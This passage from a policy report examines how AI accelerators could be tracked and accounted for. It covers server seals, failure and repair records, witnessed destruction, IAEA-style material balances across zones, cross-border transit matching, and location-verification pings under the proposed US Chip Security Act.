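The amount of work the seals save depends on the size of the sealed unit. If the 200 failures in the example happen at random, technicians will open about 15 percent of the servers in three months. Inspectors would need to recount the accelerators in about 185 servers and check the seals on the other 1,065. If the same accelerators were in racks of 72 with one seal per rack, technicians would open about 76 percent of the racks, and the seals would save little work.

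Technicians cannot wait for an inspector every time an accelerator fails. They could break the server's seal themselves, note the reason, replace the unit and attach a new numbered seal in front of a camera. The new seal would not prove that the accelerator count inside was correct, so the server would go on the list for the next inspection.

A tamper-proof enclosure would protect a server better than a seal would, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists designing and manufacturing one among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

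Cameras can show who opened a server and when. The MIRI study suggests that inspectors get access to the data center's own cameras or, more likely, install their own, pointed at the chips. According to the study, ordinary fences and cameras should also be good enough for monitoring the exits if both sides can watch them. Cameras may still miss an accelerator hidden under a coat.

Arms control offers a precedent for checks at exits. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at a monitored plant could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so guards at a data center would also have to check people, bags and carts.

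Power readings are best for detecting large discrepancies. A meter for 10,000 H100s that is accurate to 1 percent can be off by 70 kilowatts at full load, which is the power used by 100 accelerators. The real uncertainty is larger because power use changes with the workload. A meter on a single eight-accelerator server is more useful because one missing accelerator would lower the accelerators' power use by an eighth during a test at full load. But an operator could replace the missing accelerator with a heater, so a normal reading would not prove that all eight were there.

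Baker and colleagues describe another use for power meters. Inspectors would estimate the total computing work from the readings and compare it with the work the operator declared. This could reveal undeclared computing in a data center whose chip count is correct. The meters could be added to existing equipment, but the method still has unsolved technical problems.

Power readings should not be too detailed. Harack and colleagues warn that measuring an accelerator's power 1,000 times a second can leak the data it is processing. Totals over longer periods do not carry the same risk and would be enough to choose which servers to open.

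### How often accelerators fail

In a 2024 paper on its Llama 3 model, Meta reported faults from a training run on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faulty accelerators interrupted the work 148 times and faulty accelerator memory 72 times. If each interruption involved a different unit, the annual rate was

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 percent

This figure is old and comes from one heavily used cluster, and newer accelerators may be more or less reliable. A restart may have cleared some of the faults, so it is not a return rate. The example data center, with 200 failures in three months, has a similar rate of 8 percent a year.

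At an annual failure rate of 9 percent, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 25 failures a day, so accounting rules have to treat repairs as routine. Under the 2025 draft agreement, the 14-day notice for transfers would also apply to broken chips, which means about 345 failed units would be waiting to ship at any time. The draft makes an exception for emergency transfers, but only for safety or security reasons. A standing approval for shipments to a named depot would avoid the delay, if the depot were also an accounting zone.

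Frequent failures also complicate some proposals to have chips respond to regular signals over a network. Harack and colleagues point out that chips often need maintenance or stop working entirely. A chip that stops responding may be broken, stolen or switched off, so someone has to check on site.

### The route of one failed accelerator

When accelerator A fails, a technician takes it out of the server, installs a spare and puts A in the retirement store. Nothing has crossed the zone's boundary, so its total stays the same, but the record should now list A as failed. In some servers, the technician has to remove the whole board. Seven working accelerators might then leave the zone with a failed one, and the shipping record should list the condition of each.

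The depot tests A when it arrives. It may find no fault, repair A or decide that A is beyond repair. To save time, it may also send the customer another unit, B, from its own stock.

| Day | Zone | Entry | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data center | Move from the hall to the retirement store | 0 | |
| 3 | Data center | Shipment | −1 | |
| 6 | Depot | Receipt | +1 | |
| 7 | Depot | Shipment | | −1 |
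| 10 | Data center | Receipt | | +1 |

Each zone ends with as many accelerators as it started with. Some suppliers send the replacement first, and the data center then has one extra unit until it ships A.

Clerks might record the exchange as "A repaired and returned". The totals would still be right, but both zones' records would place A at the data center while it was at the depot. The depot could then repair A and sell it without creating a gap in its own books. At the next physical inventory, the data center would find that A was missing and that B was not on its list. If the depot had put A's label on B, the inventory might not reveal the swap.

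The depot's books also need to show where Unit B came from. Otherwise, it could be a smuggled accelerator or one that another owner had reported as destroyed.

### Repairs that change the unit

A repair depot's accounts have to specify which part counts as the accelerator. The dies and the memory share one package, which sits on a circuit board with power components and connectors. The package does the computing, so the accounts should track the package. If the serial number is only on the board, a package moved to another board will be listed under a different number.

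| What the depot does | Entry | Change in the depot's number of accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs A on its own board | A changes from failed to working | 0 |
| Moves A's package to another board | New board on A's record | 0 |
| Puts A's good package on failed unit B's good board | New board on A's record, and A becomes working; B's package stays on the books as failed | 0 |
| Removes usable dies or memory from B's package | Conversion entry: one accelerator becomes separate parts | −1 |
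| Puts B in the scrap store | New location on B's record | 0 |
| Destroys B in front of inspectors | Measured discard | −1 |

The third row shows how a depot can make one working accelerator from two broken ones without changing the total. The 2025 draft would allow this only with permission. A strict ban would simplify the accounts but waste expensive hardware. The depot could instead record the exchange and keep B's package until someone destroys it.

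Labels don't identify a package reliably because people can move them. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter and photographs as a cheap alternative for registries that inspectors update in person. The glitter dries in a random pattern that is hard to copy, and an inspector can compare it with an earlier photograph. At a depot, the glitter would have to be on the package itself, and technicians would need a new photograph whenever a repair damaged the pattern.

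### Would a depot's balance be loose?

Nuclear scrap stores, at 4 percent, and waste stores, at 25 percent, have the widest expected uncertainties in the IAEA's list. Scrap often varies in composition, so a small sample may not represent the rest. In waste, a little uranium or plutonium may be spread through a drum of gloves, filters and tools. These large percentages usually apply to small amounts of material. A waste store holding 100 kilograms of uranium would have an uncertainty of 25 kilograms, compared with 150 kilograms for the fuel plant in the earlier example.

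Depots would not have this problem as long as the accelerators stayed whole, because a broken accelerator is as easy to count as a working one. They would be uncertain about how many of the broken units could work again. The example below uses illustrative numbers for three months.

| Entry | Failed | Working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Received | +900 | | +900 |
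| Repaired | −600 | +600 | 0 |
| Returned to customers | | −620 | −620 |
| Destroyed | −250 | | −250 |
| Book inventory | 250 | 80 | 330 |

Anyone can check the total of 330 accelerators. The split between 250 failed and 80 working units depends on tests, and some faults appear only when the chip is hot or has been running for hours. If 4 percent of the failed units passed a second test, the number of working units would rise by ten, but MUF would stay at zero. The depot should therefore keep separate accounts for failed and working units, but the total should not depend on the test.

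Accelerators have to be counted before they are shredded, because a material balance based on fragments would be imprecise. After a contractor shreds 100 accelerators, weighing the pieces cannot show whether there were 100 or 98, or whether some of the pieces came from ordinary circuit boards.

### Repair outside the accounts

In July 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China specialized in repairing restricted Nvidia accelerators, mainly H100s and A100s. One company in Shenzhen said it repaired up to 500 a month.

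A business that repairs accelerators makes broken ones more valuable. A data center in another country might sell a failed unit as electronic waste and never learn that someone had repaired it.

Independent repair also removes a chance to detect smuggling. When an owner sends an accelerator to its manufacturer for repair, staff can use the serial number to check where the unit should be. For example, a unit that a data center in Malaysia still lists as installed should not arrive from a company elsewhere. The owner of a smuggled accelerator can avoid this check by using a repair shop that does not report serial numbers.

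### Witnessed destruction

A false entry for destruction can hide a theft permanently, because no later physical inventory will look for the missing unit.

Witnessed destruction could work as follows:

1. The depot lists the serial numbers of the units it wants to destroy and keeps those units in a locked store.
2. Inspectors compare every unit with the list and with earlier photographs.
3. They remove the heat sinks from a random sample to check that the packages contain real dies and memory.
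4. They watch the units go into the shredder.
5. They sign a certificate with the serial numbers, and the depot records a measured discard.

Checking that a unit contains real dies would catch a plastic dummy but not a different broken accelerator. A depot could repair accelerator A, sell it, and put A's label on a dead unit of the same model bought as scrap. Inspectors cannot run a test on a dead unit or reliably read its serial number electronically, so they would have to rely on marks that are difficult to move, such as the glitter pattern or a number on the package. Those marks are useful only if someone recorded them while A was still in the data center.

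The method must also destroy the right parts. Breaking the circuit board leaves the package usable, and drilling through one die may leave the other die and the memory intact. Under the 2025 draft, its technical body would approve methods of destroying chips or making them permanently inoperable. An inspector can more easily confirm that a whole package has been shredded than that a chip will never work again.

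The serial numbers should stay in the records after the hardware is gone. If an accelerator with a certificate of destruction later turns up in a server, the data center should record an accidental gain. The depot would also need to correct its entry, and under the IAEA's rules the correction has to identify the earlier entry. Inspectors could then see who signed the certificate and check the other units on it.

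## Closing the balance across all zones, with numbers

Accelerators can be missing even when every zone's balance closes at zero, because goods can disappear between two zones. A regulator must therefore also compare what each zone reports sending with what the receiving zone reports getting. The example below follows five zones from January 1 to March 31. It uses the output of 21,177 accelerators from the packaging example, and all its numbers are illustrative.

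| Entry | Packaging plant | Assembler | Distributor | Data center | Repair depot | All zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 40,000 | 80 | 44,580 |
| Made | +21,177 | | | | | +21,177 |
| Received | | +20,000 | +6,400 | +18,150 | +300 | +44,850 |
| Shipped | −20,000 | −18,400 | −6,000 | −300 | −250 | −44,950 |
| Destroyed | | | | −20 | −40 | −60 |
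| Book inventory | 2,177 | 4,600 | 900 | 57,830 | 90 | 65,597 |
| Ending physical inventory | 2,177 | 4,600 | 900 | 57,830 | 90 | 65,597 |
| MUF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, shipments exceed receipts by 100. Comparing the two records for each route shows where the gap is.

| Route | Shipped | Received | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging plant to assembler | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
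| Assembler to distributor | 6,400 | 6,400 | 0 |
| Assembler to data center | 12,000 | 12,000 | 0 |
| Distributor to data center | 6,000 | 5,900 | 100 |
| Data center to repair depot | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Repair depot to data center | 250 | 250 | 0 |

The data center booked only 5,900 because a whole consignment of 100 never arrived. If a consignment had instead arrived 100 short, the data center would have booked 6,000 and then a difference of 100, and the final result would have been the same.

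The gap narrows the search to one route, but it does not identify a thief. Someone at the distributor could have recorded a shipment and sold the goods elsewhere. The freight forwarder could have lost the goods, or a worker at the data center could have taken a crate from the dock before anyone recorded its arrival. Investigators would next check the seals and the proof of delivery.

If the five sites formed a single zone, the transfers between them would drop out of the calculation.

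| Entry | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 44,580 |
| Made | +21,177 |
| Destroyed | −60 |
| Book inventory | 65,697 |
| Ending physical inventory | 65,597 |
| MUF | 100 |

The merged zone shows the loss but not its location. An equation connects the two sets of accounts:

MUF(merged zone) = sum of the zones' MUF + sum of (shipped − received) on all routes

In the example, this is 100 = 0 + 100. A regulator who divided the network into zones but never matched the transfers would see only five zeros and be worse off than with a single zone.

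### Losses inside a zone and false records

Now suppose all 6,000 accelerators arrived and someone later stole 100 from the data center. The shipment and receipt records would match, but the data center's balance would show the loss.

In another version, the 100 accelerators disappear in transit, but both the distributor and the data center took part in the theft. The data center records 6,000 arrivals and reports a count of 57,930, although it has only 57,830.

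| | Loss in transit | Loss inside the data center | Both parties falsify records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped by the distributor, according to its books | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Received from the distributor, according to the data center | 5,900 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Data center's book inventory | 57,830 | 57,930 | 57,930 |
| Data center's reported count | 57,830 | 57,830 | 57,930 |
| Gap on the route | 100 | 0 | 0 |
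| Data center's MUF | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| MUF of the merged zone | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The IAEA's glossary calls the first two methods diversion into shipper/receiver difference and diversion into MUF. When both parties falsify their records, no calculation based on the reports can reveal the theft, so inspectors have to check the hardware. If they looked for a random 3 percent of the units on the data center's list, or about 1,740, they would have a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one missing unit.

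The conspirators could also have agreed to report a shipment of 5,900. The data center's books would then be correct, but the distributor would have to claim a stock of 1,000 instead of 900. About 30 random checks at the distributor would give inspectors the same 95 percent chance. Conspirators would therefore prefer to put the nonexistent accelerators on the books of the largest zone.

A false record of destruction would be even safer for the data center. If it recorded 6,000 arrivals and claimed to have destroyed 120 accelerators instead of 20, its books would match the 57,830 accelerators in the building.

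Apart from imports and exports, the merged balance depends only on the opening stock, production, destruction and the final count. To hide a theft, someone must understate one of the first two or overstate one of the last two. If inspectors could verify all four figures, they would detect a loss from the network even if every transfer record were false, though they might not know where it happened.

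### Correlated falsification in reprocessing plants

*Integrated International Safeguards Concepts for Fuel Reprocessing* (Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues, 1981) examines the same problem for nuclear plants, using one at Barnwell, South Carolina, as its example. It lists three ways an operator can falsify a material balance: understating inputs, overstating outputs and overstating the current inventory. An overstated output from one area becomes an overstated input to the next, so the chance of detecting a diversion in one area depends partly on the safeguards in its neighbors.

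A shorter paper, *The Role of Materials Accounting in Integrated Safeguards Systems for Reprocessing Plants* (Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues, 1981), works out where various false entries would show up.

| False entry | Effect on the accounts |
|---|---|
| The fuel area overstates the plutonium it sends to chemical separation | The separation area shows a loss |
| The fuel area understates the plutonium it sends | The fuel area shows a loss, but possibly too late |
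| The fuel area overstates its waste | No loss appears, so the rules need a low limit on plutonium in waste |
| The fuel area or the plutonium store overstates its inventory | No loss appears |

The second entry is the least obvious. Suppose the fuel area sends 100 kilograms of plutonium to the separation area but records only 92. The separation area now has 8 kilograms more than its books show, so someone can steal 8 kilograms of purified plutonium from it without creating a gap in its balance. The loss appears in the fuel area's balance instead.

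An assembler could help hide a theft at the data center by shipping it 12,100 accelerators and recording 12,000. Someone could then steal 100 older units from the data center, and the loss would appear in the assembler's books instead. Checking serial numbers would help, because the data center would hold 100 accelerators that were not on its list, and 100 listed ones would be missing.

Hakkila and colleagues also calculated how likely inspectors were to detect the removal of 8 kilograms of plutonium within seven days, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

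| Area | Inspectors use only their own data | Inspectors also use the operator's unverified data |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cutting and dissolving | 64% | 56% |
| Chemical separation | 97% | 94% |
| Plutonium store holding 9.9 tonnes | 26% | 21% |

These figures assume that the inspectors' data are genuine and that inspectors can measure as accurately as the operator. The store's figure is only 26 percent because a small measurement error on 9.9 tonnes is a large amount of plutonium. With a stock of 1 tonne, it would rise to 99 percent. A large stock of accelerators would also be harder to inspect, but only because inspectors would need a larger sample.

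Hakkila and colleagues also give a formula for combining accounting with other safeguards. Leaving out the inspectors' additional activities, it is

overall assurance = 1 − (1 − accounting × reliability of its data) × (1 − surveillance × reliability of its data)

In an illustrative chip zone, accounts might detect 95 percent of thefts and cameras 80 percent, if the data are genuine. The overall assurance is 99 percent if both sets of data are completely reliable, but about 90 percent if the reliability of the accounting data falls to 50 percent. The team warned that nobody could properly measure these factors, so the result is only a rough guide. The formula also assumes that the safeguards are independent, but if the data center's managers control both the books and the cameras, they can falsify both.

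### Cut-off dates and late entries

The totals for the five zones make sense only if they all describe the same moment. According to the IAEA's accounting handbook, a physical inventory listing covers what was present at midnight on the day of the inventory, and changes on that day count as having happened before the inventory. If the inventory takes several days, the listing uses an agreed date, usually the last day.

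For a worldwide network, the rules would also have to specify a time zone. At the end of March, midnight in California comes 15 hours after midnight in Taiwan. A crate that leaves a warehouse at a Taiwanese airport just after midnight on April 1 could reach a warehouse in California late on March 31, local time. Both warehouses could honestly include it in their March 31 inventories. If the crate held 80 accelerators, the merged balance would show 80 too many. Setting every site's cut-off at midnight Universal Time, which is 8 a.m. in Taiwan and 5 p.m. in California, would avoid this.

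If the distributor counts on March 20 instead, it can add later receipts and subtract later shipments to estimate its stock on March 31. But the estimate would miss a theft on March 25, and the different count dates would let the distributor lend accelerators to another zone for that zone's count.

Goods in transit will also cause gaps at the cut-off. In the example, the missing 100 might be on a truck on March 31 and arrive on April 2, so the regulator should first treat the gap as an open shipment.

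Late entries can create errors in two successive quarters. Suppose the data center receives 240 accelerators on March 30, but a clerk forgets to record them until April 10.

| How the clerk dates the entry | MUF, January to March | MUF, April to June |
|---|---|---|
| April 10, when the clerk makes the entry | −240 | +240 |
| March 30, when the delivery arrived | 0, after a correction | 0 |

If the entry has the date the clerk made it, the accelerators appear twice in the second quarter's books, first in the opening inventory and then as a receipt. The entry should therefore have the delivery date, with a separate field for the date the clerk made the entry.

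A different rule applies to a shipper/receiver difference, which the IAEA's system dates to the day the receiver establishes it, even if the delivery came earlier. Suppose the data center booked a delivery at the shipper's figure on March 29, counted its stock on March 31, and on April 3 traced a shortage of 100 to that delivery. It would have a MUF of 100 in the first quarter and −100 in the second, and a transit loss would look like a loss inside the data center. Staff should therefore check all deliveries before the inventory or list the unchecked ones separately.

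Reporting deadlines affect how soon anyone can notice a gap. Under the IAEA's rule that reports are due 30 days after the end of the month, the distributor could report a March 2 shipment as late as April 30, 59 days later. A 14-day limit on air freight would be of little use with that deadline. Chip companies already keep electronic shipping records, so a regulator could reasonably require reports within a day or two.

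### Matching records across borders

Suppose the distributor is in Singapore and the data center is in Malaysia. Singapore's regulator records an export of 6,000 accelerators, and Malaysia's records an import of 5,900. Each country's accounts balance on their own, so someone has to compare the two records to find the discrepancy of 100.

The IAEA does this itself for nuclear material and calls it transit matching. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) reports that the IAEA received about 900,000 transaction reports a year, of which about 500,000 concerned domestic or foreign transfers. Its software could automatically match about 95 percent of the domestic transfers but only 25 percent of the foreign ones, and staff had to examine the rest. If a tenth of the 500,000 were foreign, staff would have to examine 37,500 foreign and 22,500 domestic reports.

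Some transfers stay unmatched for years or decades. According to Gilligan and colleagues, inaccurate reports cause more of the delay than late ones. The receiver may use a different batch name or enter its own weight instead of the shipper's. Nuclear-weapon states report some transfers voluntarily, so one party may report a transfer that the other doesn't.

Representatives of the IAEA, Euratom, the United States, Canada and Japan discussed such problems at a 2016 meeting. In one of their exercises, a country reported an export, but the ship broke down and returned without delivering it. In another, the recipient's code belonged to a plant that had already closed. Each case would leave an open entry until someone corrected it, even though no theft was involved.

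The recommendations that came out of the meeting include:

- receivers should repeat the shipper's batch name and quantities
- national authorities should check domestic transfers before they send reports to the IAEA
- each country should have one permanent contact for questions about matching
- major trading partners should notify each other of shipments and confirm receipts

Accelerators should be easier to match than batches of uranium because each can have a permanent serial number. Even so, a government may still not want to tell another where its chips are. An international body could match the reports confidentially and tell the two governments only about discrepancies. Without such a body, pairs of countries could exchange records, but they might lose track of a shipment that passes through a third country.

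### What balanced books leave out

The balance for the five zones could close perfectly even if an undeclared sixth zone existed. A secret fab could supply a secret packaging plant and data center without changing any figure in the example, and so could a declared fab that processes unrecorded wafers.

The accounts also don't show how people use declared chips, so they wouldn't reveal a training run above the 2025 draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations. If all 57,830 accelerators in the data center were H100s and worked together as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume for small clusters, they could reach that limit in about five hours, and inspectors would count the same number of chips before and after.

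The IAEA faces similar problems. Its glossary gives an example of misuse in which an operator secretly puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor and removes it after some of it has turned into plutonium. Inspectors may notice this material moving in and out of the reactor. A forbidden training run, however, needs no new hardware, and its product is a file that someone can copy over a network.

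### How the IAEA evaluates a whole state

Until the early 1990s, the IAEA focused on the material and plants that states had declared. It began to look for undeclared material and activities as well after cases in several countries showed that this focus was not enough. The IAEA cites North Korea as one of those cases.

In 1993 it began a program to check the completeness of states' declarations as well as their correctness. A declaration is correct if everything on the list is accurate, and complete if nothing is missing from the list. The program led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, under which states provide more information and give inspectors wider access. In countries with comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA now has three aims:

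- to detect the diversion of declared material from declared sites
- to detect undeclared production or processing at declared sites
- to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country

Material balances contribute most to the first aim. To plan work on all three, IAEA analysts use acquisition path analysis. They list the technically plausible ways the state could obtain one significant quantity of material for a weapon, without judging whether it intends to. In one path in the glossary, the state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and turns the plutonium into metal at an undeclared site.

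The analysts set a goal for detecting activity on each path and choose inspections and other checks to meet it. They also consider six factors specific to the state, including its technical capabilities, the quality of its accounting system and its cooperation with the IAEA.

If a state has an additional protocol and the IAEA finds no sign of any of the three problems, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. The IAEA acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance, and the conclusion's reliability depends on how thorough the search was.

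A chip regime could use the same kind of analysis. In one path to a secret cluster, a fab would report working dies as failures, an undeclared plant would package them and an undeclared data center would run them. Checks on rejected dies, memory purchases and power use could each expose one step, and inspectors would need to detect only one to uncover the scheme. The regime would first have to decide how many accelerators matter, as the IAEA has done for plutonium and uranium, because a path to 100 accelerators is much harder to block than a path to 100,000.

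### Adapting state evaluation to AI

Krawec's 2026 study, which proposes the hardware inventory report for data centers, examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. It takes no position on creating an international AI agency. Krawec groups the IAEA's information into what states report, what inspectors collect and what comes from other sources, such as news reports or other governments. Analysts compare the three, so a state that wants to hide something has to keep its story consistent across all of them.

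An equivalent of the IAEA's Open Source Information System is the most feasible of the three tools that Krawec discusses in detail. The IAEA's system automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software labels each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts then correct the labels and discard useless items, which takes five minutes to an hour a day.

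A public version for AI could cover company disclosures, patents, model releases and shipments of computing hardware. Independent researchers could build it without permission from governments or AI companies. It would probably work best for finding large undeclared data centers, because they need land, construction workers and a power supply, but the theft of 100 accelerators might leave no public trace.

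Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reports by AI developers, which could include summaries of their computing use and the results of safety tests. Such summaries would describe what the chips are doing, which chip counts cannot show. Inspectors could compare them with a data center's power records, but if one company supplied both, agreement between them would prove little.

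## Whether a chip registry makes zones unnecessary

Accountants can't tell one gram of uranium from another, so they draw a boundary, measure what enters and leaves, and check whether the difference matches the change in the stock inside. An AI accelerator, however, can keep one serial number from its final test until its destruction. A database can list its owner and address, and software may be able to show roughly where it is, so a regulator could ask about each unit directly. If that works, chips don't need a method designed for material that can't be identified piece by piece, and chip companies would be paying for boundaries, counts and reports that one database could replace.

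A chip registry would remove much of the need for zones, because a regulator could use serial numbers to trace a missing unit to its last recorded holder even if the whole country had a single balance. But fuel assemblies have identifiers too, and the IAEA still treats reactors as material balance areas. Assemblies cannot report their location, so the case against zones depends largely on how well location checks for chips work.

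### Directories and transfer registers

A directory of chip owners, like the register in the 2025 draft agreement, lists who holds which accelerators on a given date. A transfer register records every sale or move. If company A sells an accelerator to B in January and B sells it to C in February, a quarterly directory would list A and then C. A transfer register would also show B, who may be the smuggler.

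The United States has neither for exported chips. In *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the Bureau of Industry and Security has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. CNAS proposes requiring notices of exports, reexports and ownership transfers, which would amount to a transfer register for controlled chips. It also wants chip designers to add software that would let owners prove a chip is not in China.

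### How a ping locates a chip

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET wrote a report that compared five ways to check a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation can use satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or the time a signal takes to travel from the chip to a trusted server and back (a delay-based check, or ping). Feldgoise discussed the report with Tavenner in October 2026.

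In a typical design, the server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The chip cannot prepare its reply in advance because the number is new each time. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

distance ≤ ½ × 200 km per ms × round-trip time

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, but it could also come from a nearby chip on a busy network. A slow reply is therefore only a reason to test again or investigate.

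An owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore considers delay-based checks harder to falsify than GPS, although they are less precise, which matters near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so even a 2-millisecond reply to a server there would not rule out a site across the border. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key and puts it on a computer in the approved country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against such tampering, possibly by states, among the unsolved research problems.

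IAPS estimates that a software-only ping system would cost under $1 million over several years. The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

The team also judged whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations and inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious cases.

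### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved a version on March 26, 2026, which cleared it for a vote of the full House, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable," make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

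The mechanism could be periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved destination instead of a ping. Rehman objects that periodic visits need not be random, so a company could prepare for them.

An inventory at an approved address is close to the physical inventory of an accounting zone. To calculate material unaccounted for (MUF), the Commerce Department would also need a record of everything that entered or left that address. The requirement would not cover accelerators sold inside the United States, where the Hao Global smuggling scheme began.

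In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." In an interview that *MIT Technology Review* published in November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia had privately told him that tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalled the reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

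Foster's account is plausible but comes from one side. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, similarly reports that Nvidia called software for location checks "technically feasible to develop," and says that prototypes already work on H100s. Trade associations want proof at a global scale first, which nobody can provide without a global deployment. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to two sources quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. But Google controls both the chips and the data centers, so its experience does not show how tracking would work if a chip's owner tried to defeat it.

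The bill's best chance of passing is now as part of the annual defense bill. In November, it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a set of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). At a committee hearing that day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

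On November 30, without waiting for the law, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI computing (neoclouds) to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for government audits. The software covers more than 100,000 processors, a small part of the millions in use. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country chips were in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). If the software works like an ordinary inventory management tool, it is a type of tool that the CSET team does not consider secure enough.

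### Accelerators that do not reply

A chip registry without location checks records only what companies claim. If a company registers 10,000 accelerators and then sells 200 without reporting it, the registry will still list 10,000 until someone checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds a similar weakness in existing rules on AI computing, which rely on companies' self-reported figures. Pinging the chips would let a regulator check many of the registry's claims automatically, but only for accelerators that are switched on and connected.

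| Situation | Registry with pings | Count of the zone |
|---|---|---|
| A unit runs in a declared data center | Rough location | Unit in its slot |
| An unsold unit is in its box | No reply, as expected | Unit on the shelf |
| A thief takes a boxed unit and keeps it offline | No reply, as expected | One unit missing |
| A thief takes a unit from a running server | Unexpected silence, perhaps within a day | One unit missing at the next count |
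| A server contains a dummy with a copied label | No reply where one is due | Nothing wrong, unless inspectors test the unit |
| A declared site holds an unregistered unit | Nothing | One unit too many |
| A secret site holds an unregistered unit | Nothing | Nothing |

Pings work better than counts in two of these rows. In the Supermicro case, the alleged dummy servers would have shown up as missing pings from thousands of accelerators at a company that was supposed to be running them.

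Missed connections would not promptly reveal a theft from a warehouse. In the earlier example of five zones, 7,767 of the 65,597 accelerators, or 12 percent, are outside the data center, mostly in trays, crates or depots. Accelerators in storage are not expected to connect, so stealing 100 from the distributor would not change the number of unexpected silences. A rule that every accelerator must connect within, say, 60 days of its sale would eventually expose the theft, but slow sales would delay this.

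Chips in data centers also often fail to respond. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, about 14 of the 57,830 accelerators in the example would fail each day. A thief could take three accelerators a day and report them as broken, and someone would have to visit the retirement store to find out. Data centers that stay off the internet for security reasons would need visits too.

### A complete count and someone to answer for it

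Warehouse auditors pick items from the list and look for them on the shelves to find missing goods, then pick items from the shelves and look for them on the list to find unrecorded ones. A registry naturally supports the first check. Suppose it lists 10,000 accelerators at a data center and inspectors find all of them, but the halls also contain 400 unlisted ones. Inspectors who work only from the list may never find the extra 400, which could be smuggled goods or hidden output from a fab.

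For the second check, inspectors need to know which rooms to search before they can call the count complete, and a zone boundary defines those rooms. It also determines who has to explain a discrepancy, since the owner listed in the registry may be an investor who has never seen the hardware.

A registry could add fields for the company with physical custody of each chip and the building where it is kept. It could then produce a total for every building, and the regulator could require each company to count its stock. The registry would then effectively be a system of zones. Adding fields would not install scanners at the exits, so the regulator would still have to check that each company could record every chip that left.

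### Who sees the records

Zones might also let inspectors verify totals without seeing every owner's records. A data center could declare 10,000 accelerators of one model, and inspectors could count them without learning who owned or rented each one. This is an advantage over a central directory, which would reveal a country's whole distribution of chips to anyone who broke into it.

The advantage shrinks once inspectors want to detect swaps, because they then need serial numbers. As a compromise, the operator could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its full list before they arrive. The inspectors would choose some slots, the operator would reveal only those entries, and the inspectors would use the fingerprint to check whether they have been changed. But the inspectors could not tell whether the same serial number appeared in another company's list. Some central body would have to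 compare the lists, even if it worked with encrypted numbers.

Reports on a single company's zone can also give away business secrets, so both systems would need limits on who can read the records.

Governments may object more strongly to pings than to counts. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, The Decoder reports in *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia denies there are any. Under a treaty, a country might rather show inspectors a server than run another country's tracking software on it.

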